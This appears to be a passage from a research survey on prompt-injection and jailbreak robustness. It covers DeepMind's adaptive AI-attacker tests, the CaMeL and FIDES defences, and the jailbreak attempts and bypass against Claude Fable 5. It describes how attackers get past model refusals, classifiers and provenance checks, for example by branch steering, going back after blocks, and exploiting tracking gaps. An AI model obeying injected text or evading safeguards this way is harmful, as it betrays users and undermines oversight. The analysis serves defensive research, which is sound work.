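The larger uncertainty is about attacks that the test didn't include. Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive, but it doesn't report that the red-teamers rewrote their attacks after auto mode blocked them, as Nasr and colleagues did against the defences they broke. In February, Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in coding, yet in the test published in July, Shade broke 23 of 40 coding scenarios on its successor, Opus 4.8. The two tests differ, so the newer model wasn't necessarily weaker, but the earlier 0% clearly didn't mean that injection into coding agents was solved.

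OpenAI describes resistance to injection as a "hard, open problem", and Anthropic's figures are compatible with that. They support only the more limited conclusion that a user of Claude Cowork with auto mode on is well protected against attacks like those in the test. A live bug bounty, in which people attack the newest model directly, would be stronger evidence. Anthropic had reported results from one in earlier system cards, but was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the July figures.

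## Google DeepMind's November 2026 test with AI attackers

By autumn 2026, some Gemini and Claude models failed on fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the Arena. To test whether this meant prompt injection was solved, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran AI attackers against seven models in November. Even the most robust, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, eventually failed in 34 of 100 scenarios.

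There was already reason to distrust the low scores, because participants had written their attacks for an older generation of models, and attacks on weak models rarely carry over to strong ones. These attacks would probably fail on a more robust successor even if it had weaknesses of its own.

### One unrelated tool call

The 100 scenarios are synthetic. Gemini generated the tools, the users' requests and the tools' replies, and automated checks removed implausible scenarios. In each scenario, the agent has tools from two unrelated areas. The user's request requires tools from only one area, and the attacker tries to get the agent to make a single call to a tool from the other. In one example, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a blood pressure reading in a health tracker. The attacker can write text only in the reply from the last tool the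 agent uses for the user's task.

Before inserting an attack, the researchers had each model work on the user's task until it made the expected series of tool calls, so every model reached the injection. Other tests can't always guarantee this. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) could not fully separate Claude Haiku's resistance to injected instructions from its reluctance to call tools. An agent that never opens an email can't follow the instructions in it, even if it would have followed them after reading the email.

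Cooperating AI agents searched for attacks, with at most 320 tries per scenario. The researchers switched off the safety classifiers and other defences that Google puts around its Gemini models. An attack counted as successful only if the model's next turn included the target call with every number correct and any text nearly identical to what the attacker wanted. In INFUSE, an agent counted as compromised once it began to comply.

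### Why the attacker's goal is harmless

In most earlier tests the attacker wanted something plainly harmful, and a model can avoid a harmful action for two reasons. If the supplier's email tells Ana's assistant to forward her invoices to an outside address, the assistant may ignore the instruction because an email has no authority over it. Or it may treat the instruction as valid but refuse because sending invoices to a stranger looks like theft. Both count as resistance, but in the second case the assistant might still obey an email that asked for something harmless.

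Let a be the probability that the model treats the injected instruction as one it should follow, and r the probability that it then declines because the action looks harmful. The attack success rate is

a(1 − r).

A hypothetical model with a = 20% and r = 95% would fail on only 1% of harmful injections. Its developer might conclude that it almost never accepts injected instructions, when it would accept one in five. If the injected goal is harmless, r is close to zero, so the measured failure rate is close to a.

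Kurakin and colleagues give two reasons to care about unwanted calls that look harmless. An agent that makes calls its user never wanted is following instructions badly, whatever the calls do. An attacker could also combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful action, as when routine file operations together amount to a ransomware attack. The second argument is plausible, but each goal in this test was a single call, so the results don't show whether a model would carry out the whole series. A single ordinary action can also do damage. In the Arena, marking an email as read was harmful only because the email concerned a contract deadline.

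The researchers did not run the same scenarios with harmful goals, so they have no estimate of r for any model. Argon might fail far less often when the attacker's goal is harmful.

A harmless goal doesn't completely isolate obedience either. In their paper on *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI training dataset for the instruction hierarchy, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) warn that failures to respect the hierarchy can be hard to tell apart from failures to follow instructions at all. In the DeepMind test, a model that obeyed the attacker but got one number wrong would count as having resisted.

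The score also doesn't distinguish a model that handles the injected text as data from one that omits it. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) describes this as a general gap in injection benchmarks. If Ana asks for a full translation of the supplier's email, an assistant that leaves out the sentence about the invoices avoids the attack but gives her an incomplete translation.

### Results against the strongest attacker

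Gemini 4 Argon was also the strongest attacker. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed, so higher figures mean a more robust model. Each column heading gives the attacking model and the number of attempts.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
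| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Argon's result is compatible with a failure rate below 1% on carried-over attacks, because the result counts scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, while the failure rate counts individual attempts. If the attackers used their full budget wherever they failed, they made roughly 27,000 attempts against Argon and succeeded in 34 scenarios, or about once in 800 attempts. Even that low rate leaves a third of the scenarios open to an attacker who can keep trying.

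The later tries were at least as productive as the earlier ones. Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios within 150 tries. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and every further try equally likely to succeed, the share within 320 tries would have been

0.87^(320/150) = 74%.

With fixed attacks, as in Gray Swan's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, weaknesses cluster in some scenarios, so extra tries add less than such a formula predicts. In Google DeepMind's test, they added more than predicted, and the measured share was 66%. This would be expected if the attackers learned from their failures, but with only 100 scenarios the difference could be due to chance.

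The last three models in the table are Chinese open-weight models that do well on standard capability tests, yet each resisted attack in only one of 100 scenarios at the full budget. Nguyen and colleagues likewise concluded from INFUSE that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. The Gemini results also suggest that training matters a great deal. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the attacker, resistance rose from 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 79% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and improved general ability is unlikely to explain such a large jump between neighbouring versions.

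### How much the attacker's ability matters

In the main comparison, none of the three Flash attackers broke Argon in any scenario within 150 tries, so a developer who had tested it only against them would have reported a perfect score. When Argon was the attacker, it broke the defending Argon in 13 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the weaker attackers in about three quarters of scenarios and Argon in about one third.

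Averaged over all seven models under attack, resistance was 42.1% against both Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 38.7% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23.1% against Argon. Most of the evidence in this comparison that stronger attackers do better therefore comes from Argon.

In another comparison, which included attackers from other companies, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries. Kurakin and colleagues compared these results with each attacker's score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. Models with higher scores were generally better at injection. Argon ranked first in both, but GLM-5.3 was no better an attacker than Kimi K3 despite scoring far higher on ExploitBench (54.4% against 32.2%). Five attackers are too few to establish how closely the two abilities are related.

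Some of the smaller differences may also be noise. With Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash, resistance was 11% in the main comparison and 17% in the other.

When the researchers let Gemini 3.8 Flash see Argon's private reasoning, it broke Argon in 8% of scenarios within 150 tries, compared with none when the reasoning was hidden. Argon's perfect score therefore depended on keeping its reasoning hidden as well as on the attacker's ability.

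There is earlier evidence of a similar pattern in jailbreaks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects. For a given target, the success rate p followed an S-shaped curve, which has the form

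log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × (attacker's capability − target's capability),

where α and β are constants fitted to that target. Success drops sharply once the target becomes more capable than the attacker.

Panfilov and colleagues predicted from this that people would find new models harder and harder to jailbreak, because human ability stays roughly fixed while models improve. If the same is true of prompt injection, it would help explain why AI attackers still succeed where attacks from human contests no longer do. But capability alone can't explain the DeepMind results, since even Gemini 3.6 Flash broke the three open-weight models in more than 90% of scenarios. Panfilov and colleagues found exceptions in the opposite direction, four early Llama models that were much more robust than their capability predicted. They took this as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model for longer.

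*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first offered the model to a select group of trusted cyber defenders, so few outsiders had an attacker like it at launch. The DeepMind researchers also ran their Gemini attackers without safety classifiers. An ordinary customer may find that a model refuses to help. Hofer and colleagues found that safety-trained models sometimes refused to write injections.

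However, anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so their 3% is probably a better guide than Argon's 13% to what an outsider could have achieved within 150 tries that autumn. That figure will become less reliable as open-weight models improve, and a deployed agent has to withstand attackers that did not exist when its developer tested it.

### How far the results apply

The test was in some ways easier for the attackers than a real attack would be. As in earlier adaptive tests, they saw the response to each try and could make hundreds of tries on the same situation. A real attacker can practise on their own copy of Ana's assistant, but its tools and the conversation will differ from hers.

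Other features of the test may have made the models look more robust than they are. The researchers scored only the turn after the injection, so an agent that obeyed a few steps later counted as resisting. They also required an almost exact match to count an attack as successful. The resistance figures are therefore not a simple lower bound on how well the models would resist attacks in a real mailbox, even apart from the harmless goals and synthetic tasks.

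The headline figure is uncertain because the test used only 100 scenarios. If these were a random sample of similar scenarios, Argon's true resistance at the full budget could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 75%. Sampling error does not explain the much larger gap between Argon and the open-weight models.

Comparisons between companies need more caution. All the closed models in the study are Google's, so it doesn't rank Argon against Claude or GPT models. An attacker may also be better at breaking the models it has practised on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) raises this problem with its own injection results, because Gray Swan had trained its attacker against Claude models. DeepMind's attackers had prepared on an older Gemini model. If that affected the results, it probably made the Gemini models look worse relative to the open-weight models, which still did worst.

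### Defences outside the model

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is "quite far from solved" and that effective defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone. They recommend several layers of defence.

Google had taken this approach in its products for some time. In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* described Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family so far, but Gemini 2.5 Pro later had the highest attack success rate in the Arena. Google had also put other defences around the Gemini 2.5 models, including classifiers that look for injections, removal of suspicious links, and requests for the user's confirmation. The link filter addresses the kind of route that EchoLeak used to get data out of Copilot, and it can work even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. In April 2026, Gavish wrote in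 *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection cannot be solved once and for all.

The DeepMind study gives only limited evidence of how much these layers help. In a side test, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash as Google sells it to developers, with the outside defences on. It succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries, while a publicly available attack tool succeeded in 2. Without those defences, GLM-5.3 succeeded against the same model in about 89% of the synthetic scenarios, but there it had up to 150 tries and harmless goals.

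The side test therefore can't show how much of the drop came from the outside defences. To measure that, the researchers would have to run the same attackers on the same scenarios with the defences on and off.

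## CaMeL: security that does not depend on the model resisting

Google's defences outside the model include classifiers, which can miss an injection just as a trained model can obey one. CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a system from Google DeepMind, assumes that an injection may take control of any model that processes it, and restricts what that model can affect. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

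CaMeL extends the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model plans the work from the user's request and never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model processes the untrusted content but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues found and fixed a flaw in the pattern, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

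### Sending Bob a file

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model receives her request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted version of Python, with these steps:

1. Find the latest meeting notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address from the notes.
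3. Fetch the document.
4. Send it to the address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable and never passes them to the privileged model. It also gives every value tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. Bob's address comes from the notes, so its tag shows that anyone who can edit the notes may have influenced it.

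The interpreter checks each tool call against a policy before running it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as Python functions that examine the call, its arguments and their tags, and return a decision to allow or deny it. A policy for sending documents might require that the recipient already have permission to read them. If the recipient doesn't, the software can ask Ana to approve the message.

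Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to include an instruction to delete Ana's files. The instruction has no effect, because the program contains no deletion step and the quarantined model can't add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Trusted information alone determines which sequences of tool calls are possible, and untrusted content can at most select among branches already in the program. Making the injection more persuasive or repeating it many times doesn't change which sequences are possible.

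The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with their own. The dual-LLM pattern was vulnerable to this because it would have sent the document to whatever address the quarantined model returned. CaMeL's policy stops the message because the new recipient has no permission to read the document.

Some attacks can still succeed. The attacker could change the document's name, so that Bob receives a different file that he is also allowed to read. If Ana asks for a summary of her mail, a message could make the quarantined model produce a false or empty one. The summary's tag would mark it as untrusted but wouldn't show Ana which sentence was wrong. The hardest case is a request to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file. If an attacker replaces the file, the assistant does what Ana asked and pays the attacker. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) consider such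 cases a limit of any defence that tracks where data comes from, because catching the fraud requires judging what the file means.

### Results on AgentDojo

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original evaluation, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, and agents completed a comparable share of their tasks. According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks counted as successes. One was a payment file of the kind just described. In the other, the assistant had only quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's text.

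Later tests also found CaMeL secure, but with a much larger drop in the number of tasks completed. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 66.7% of them with the policy checks off and 37.5% with the checks on. With the checks on, every attack in the completed runs failed. With so few tasks, the 37.5% could be off by more than 25 percentage points. However, CaMeL also completed 37.5% with a second model, and another team found that it completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies on. Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so they had less reason than CaMeL's designers to make it perform as well as possible.

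Planning in advance provides much of the protection, even without policies. Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, and in 97 the attack required a tool call that no sensible plan for the user's task would include. The exception was when a user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model then sometimes wrote a program that accepted a command for every available tool, which let whoever controlled the file choose among them freely. With the checks off, an attack got through this way.

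Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, also without policies, on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several others. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, and the second agent treated those instructions as a request from its user. The researchers then changed the interpreter so that agents must pass untrusted text separately from instructions, and no attack succeeded in 949 cases per model.

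Older models account for most of the average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore has little room to improve the newest models' results on a benchmark of fixed attacks. Its advantage should be larger against attackers who adapt, since they still break models that fixed attacks rarely break, but this study didn't test adaptive attacks.

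### What the design costs

The stronger models also lost less performance. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failures to the model having to commit to a plan before it knows what the tools will return. An ordinary agent can add a step when it discovers it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model foresaw the need. If Ana asks her assistant to carry out the steps her accountant listed, the privileged model can't write a useful plan, because the steps are in an email it isn't allowed to see.

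The problem is worse for agents that operate a screen, where almost every step depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan in advance for many possible screens. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents. They were also vulnerable to branch steering, in which false content on the screen leads the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan. For example, an agent whose plan includes closing cookie notices may click an advertisement that imitates one. Policies help little, because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

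Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. A rule that is too loose lets data out, and one that is too strict blocks ordinary work or triggers another approval request. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge both the work of maintaining policies and the burden on users. Willison worries that people who constantly have to approve actions will start approving everything, so that the protection depends on a tired user. CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a plan without a required approval may therefore run for a long time before it fails, and they propose checking the whole plan before it starts.

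Finally, the guarantee holds only if CaMeL's interpreter tracks every value correctly. Garby and colleagues found gaps in this tracking. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the result count as trusted. Unlike a model's general tendency to follow instructions, these gaps are software bugs that programmers can find and fix. Until they do, an attacker may be able to exploit them.

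### Information-flow control in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses similar labels but lets the agent plan one step at a time. Each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and has a set of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, x and y, the result is trusted only if both are, and

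readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Only people who may read both of two files may read a summary of them. If Ana, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dev the other, only Bob and Carla may read the summary. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient may read it.

FIDES shows the planning model any tool result that wouldn't lower the conversation's trust level, and hides the rest behind variable names. If the next step depends on hidden text, a quarantined model can answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. The attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but influences only one bit.

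Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without the restricted answers on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, an old model. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Tasks | Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
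|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 21 | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Over all 97 tasks, the completion rate works out to about 82% for the ordinary agent with no checks, 41% for the same agent with checks and 52% for FIDES. The policies stop the attacks in either design, but FIDES completes more tasks under them. A better planner helps here too. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

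### Tool filtering and the lethal trifecta

A simpler defence is tool filtering, in which a model selects the tools a task needs before the agent reads anything, and the software removes the others. In Costa and colleagues' test, filtering cut successful injections from 152 to 20. In *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it reduced the attack success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 32.9% to 0.4%, and two automated methods for refining attacks did no better. But filtering doesn't track data. When Ana asks the assistant to send Bob a file, the mail tool has to stay, and an injection can try to change the recipient.

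*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a rule that people can apply without special software, which is to avoid giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out all at once. An attacker can induce an agent with all three to steal the private data, and removing any one of them blocks the theft. Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three when Aim Labs demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack that sent data out through an image address.

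The rule is hard to follow, because an email assistant that can read and send mail has all three parts of the trifecta. It also covers only theft. Cline's triage bot had almost no private data to steal, but an attacker could still use its command line to tamper with software. Willison's broader advice, which he gave even after 6,000 emails failed to extract the secret from Irarrázaval's assistant, is not to deploy any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. After the attacks on their products, Cline and Microsoft both reduced what an injection could do.

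### Jailbreaks and distribution shift

CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user's message because they are built to carry out the user's request. In a jailbreak, however, the user is the attacker. If Ana disguises a request for a message that impersonates a bank, the privileged model receives it as a legitimate task, and every value derived from it is labelled trusted. A policy might stop the assistant from mailing the result to strangers, but it can't stop Ana from copying the text off her screen. When the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for a weapon, there may be no tool call to check. In these cases, protection depends on the model's refusals and on safety classifiers.

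These defences miss errors caused by distribution shift for another reason. The interpreter checks where a value came from, so a wrong value with a correct source label can pass its checks. If the quarantined model misreads Ana's long thread in English and Tagalog and reports a withdrawn offer as current, the summary passes every check and reaches her. Planning in advance can make such errors harder to catch. In several of the industrial tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran, an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates requested and returned data for similar ones. The privileged model had written its program before the agent replied, so the program continued with the wrong data.

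## Claude Fable 5 and the attempts to jailbreak it

CaMeL and similar designs can't stop jailbreaks, so developers rely on the model's own refusals and on safety classifiers. Anthropic used both in Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after learning of a reported bypass, the US government restricted access to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until July.

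### Refusals, a probe and a second classifier

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with more safeguards. Anthropic considered the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology too dangerous for unrestricted use, so it offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted organisations. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other things. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

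Anthropic also trained the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The classifiers work separately from that training, so a user who gets the model to comply still has to get past them.

Anthropic describes two stages of screening for cyber requests. A probe examines the main model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which is a separate language model. The two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. The probe needs little extra computation because it reuses calculations that the main model already performs. The second classifier needs more, but it examines only what the probe flags.

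Anthropic ran the model 410 times on ExploitBench, the test of how well models exploit software flaws. The classifiers flagged 407 of these runs, in which nobody tried to evade them. The flag came after 27 turns on average, out of a possible 300, so the model had usually done some of the work by then. Because of the fallback, Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tests.

### Training a classifier from written rules

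The method goes back to *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published in early 2025. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed and which is forbidden. A language model used the rules to generate many examples of both kinds. The researchers varied the examples' wording and language, added known styles of jailbreak, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. When the rules need to change, developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

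No one found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks on an early version, but that version refused too many harmless requests. A later version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used about 24% more computing power. But when Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In January 2026, Anthropic published a successor that screens in two stages, as Fable 5's safeguards do. It refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

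For Fable 5, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teamers, as in adversarial training, to find those the current version missed. Anthropic gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it expects most large-scale abuse to take that form.

Rules are hard to write for cybersecurity because much of it is dual use, meaning that the same work can help an attacker or a defender. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

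| Kind of request | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
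| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

These classifiers don't cover fraud that involves no malicious software. If Ana disguised her request for a message impersonating a bank, a different classifier might check it, or the model's training to refuse might be the only safeguard.

### Tests before the release

At launch, Anthropic said that outsiders in a bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the cyber safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But they spent nearly all of those hours attacking Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had fitted with the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked only on a single, fairly simple task. A smaller private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions,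 none successful.

Participants couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, restrictions that a real attacker might not face. The totals work out to about 36 seconds per attempt, so most attempts were probably quick tries rather than sustained work on a long task.

Anthropic's own automated red-teamer had more freedom. It used a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training, had up to 400 turns for each short task, and could go back whenever the classifiers blocked it. It completed 5% of the tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. The test is good evidence of improvement over earlier models, but the attacker was weaker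 than Fable 5, and Google DeepMind's injection tests showed how much a stronger attacker can change the result.

Anthropic also hired several outside firms, which mostly attacked Opus 4.8 running with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs found a way to make the model exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt the approach to the final version of the safeguards, and it found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware and failed. Another partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5, and none got the model to help with single harmful requests. These attacks were static, and a classifier's developers may well have seen them before.

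The UK AI Security Institute made more progress. Its red-teamers took only a few hours to find a jailbreak in the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other systems, because its researchers had to adapt their methods to long agentic tasks.

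A simple calculation helps explain why long tasks are harder. Suppose each disguised request has a 90% chance of getting past the classifiers, and a task requires 20 of them. If the chances are independent and a single block ends the attempt, the attacker completes the task with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

An attacker who can go back after each block needs only about 22 requests on average (20 / 0.9) and will eventually finish. The bounty's ban on going back may therefore have made a large difference. A request's chance of being blocked also depends on the requests before it, since a long conversation gives the classifiers more evidence. 10a Labs found that the classifiers detected the overall pattern of an attack once enough of its pieces had appeared.

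These results match what Anthropic said it expected. It claims only that the safeguards should withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, not that they are perfect. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

### The claims of a bypass

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several AI agents to write prompts and published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted what they said was the model's system prompt.

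Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. In its view, Pliny had persuaded the model to keep answering after a refusal, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not defeated the separate classifiers. The company also reviewed wider recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material.

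Pliny's screenshots are reasonable evidence that the model's refusals can be overcome, but weak evidence about the classifiers, because an answer on a sensitive topic may contain nothing the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic could more easily check which model had produced each answer, but outsiders have to trust its account of what it found. Disclosure of the system prompt matters little, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't treat their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk.

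Researchers at Amazon reported the bypass that led to the suspension. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the report, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

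Anthropic disputed the technique's importance, but not that it worked. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

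The suspension is a poor guide to how serious the bypass was. Willison quotes a news report from the time in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough to settle the matter.

### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Much of the disagreement arises because people use three different standards for a successful jailbreak. The loosest requires only an answer that the model or its classifiers should have blocked. A stricter standard requires the answer to give an attacker real help that they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The strictest requires a universal jailbreak.

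Amazon's researchers met the loosest standard, and Pliny met it at least for the model's refusals. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's result failed the second standard, because weaker models could do the same work. Neither Amazon nor Pliny showed a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that no one had yet found one for Fable 5, although experts were still looking.

Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because a cyberattack has many steps. If each step needs a new jailbreak, every failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

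In July, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn about it

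Together, the scores give a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives the attacker no new capability, the level is 0 whatever the other scores are. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably be level 0.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been very serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

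That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it's a poor measure of whether a safeguard worked. A jailbreak can drop to a lower level simply because another company releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Amazon's researchers got the model to do something the classifiers were set to block. The result was harmless, but the same weakness might have exposed more dangerous abilities, so Anthropic had good reason to fix it.

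### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards in partnership with the leading AI companies. It published its broadest results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. By then, its researchers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. Models jailbroken this way gave forbidden answers about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

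At least some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first with a publicly known method. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method. A novice would probably need far longer.

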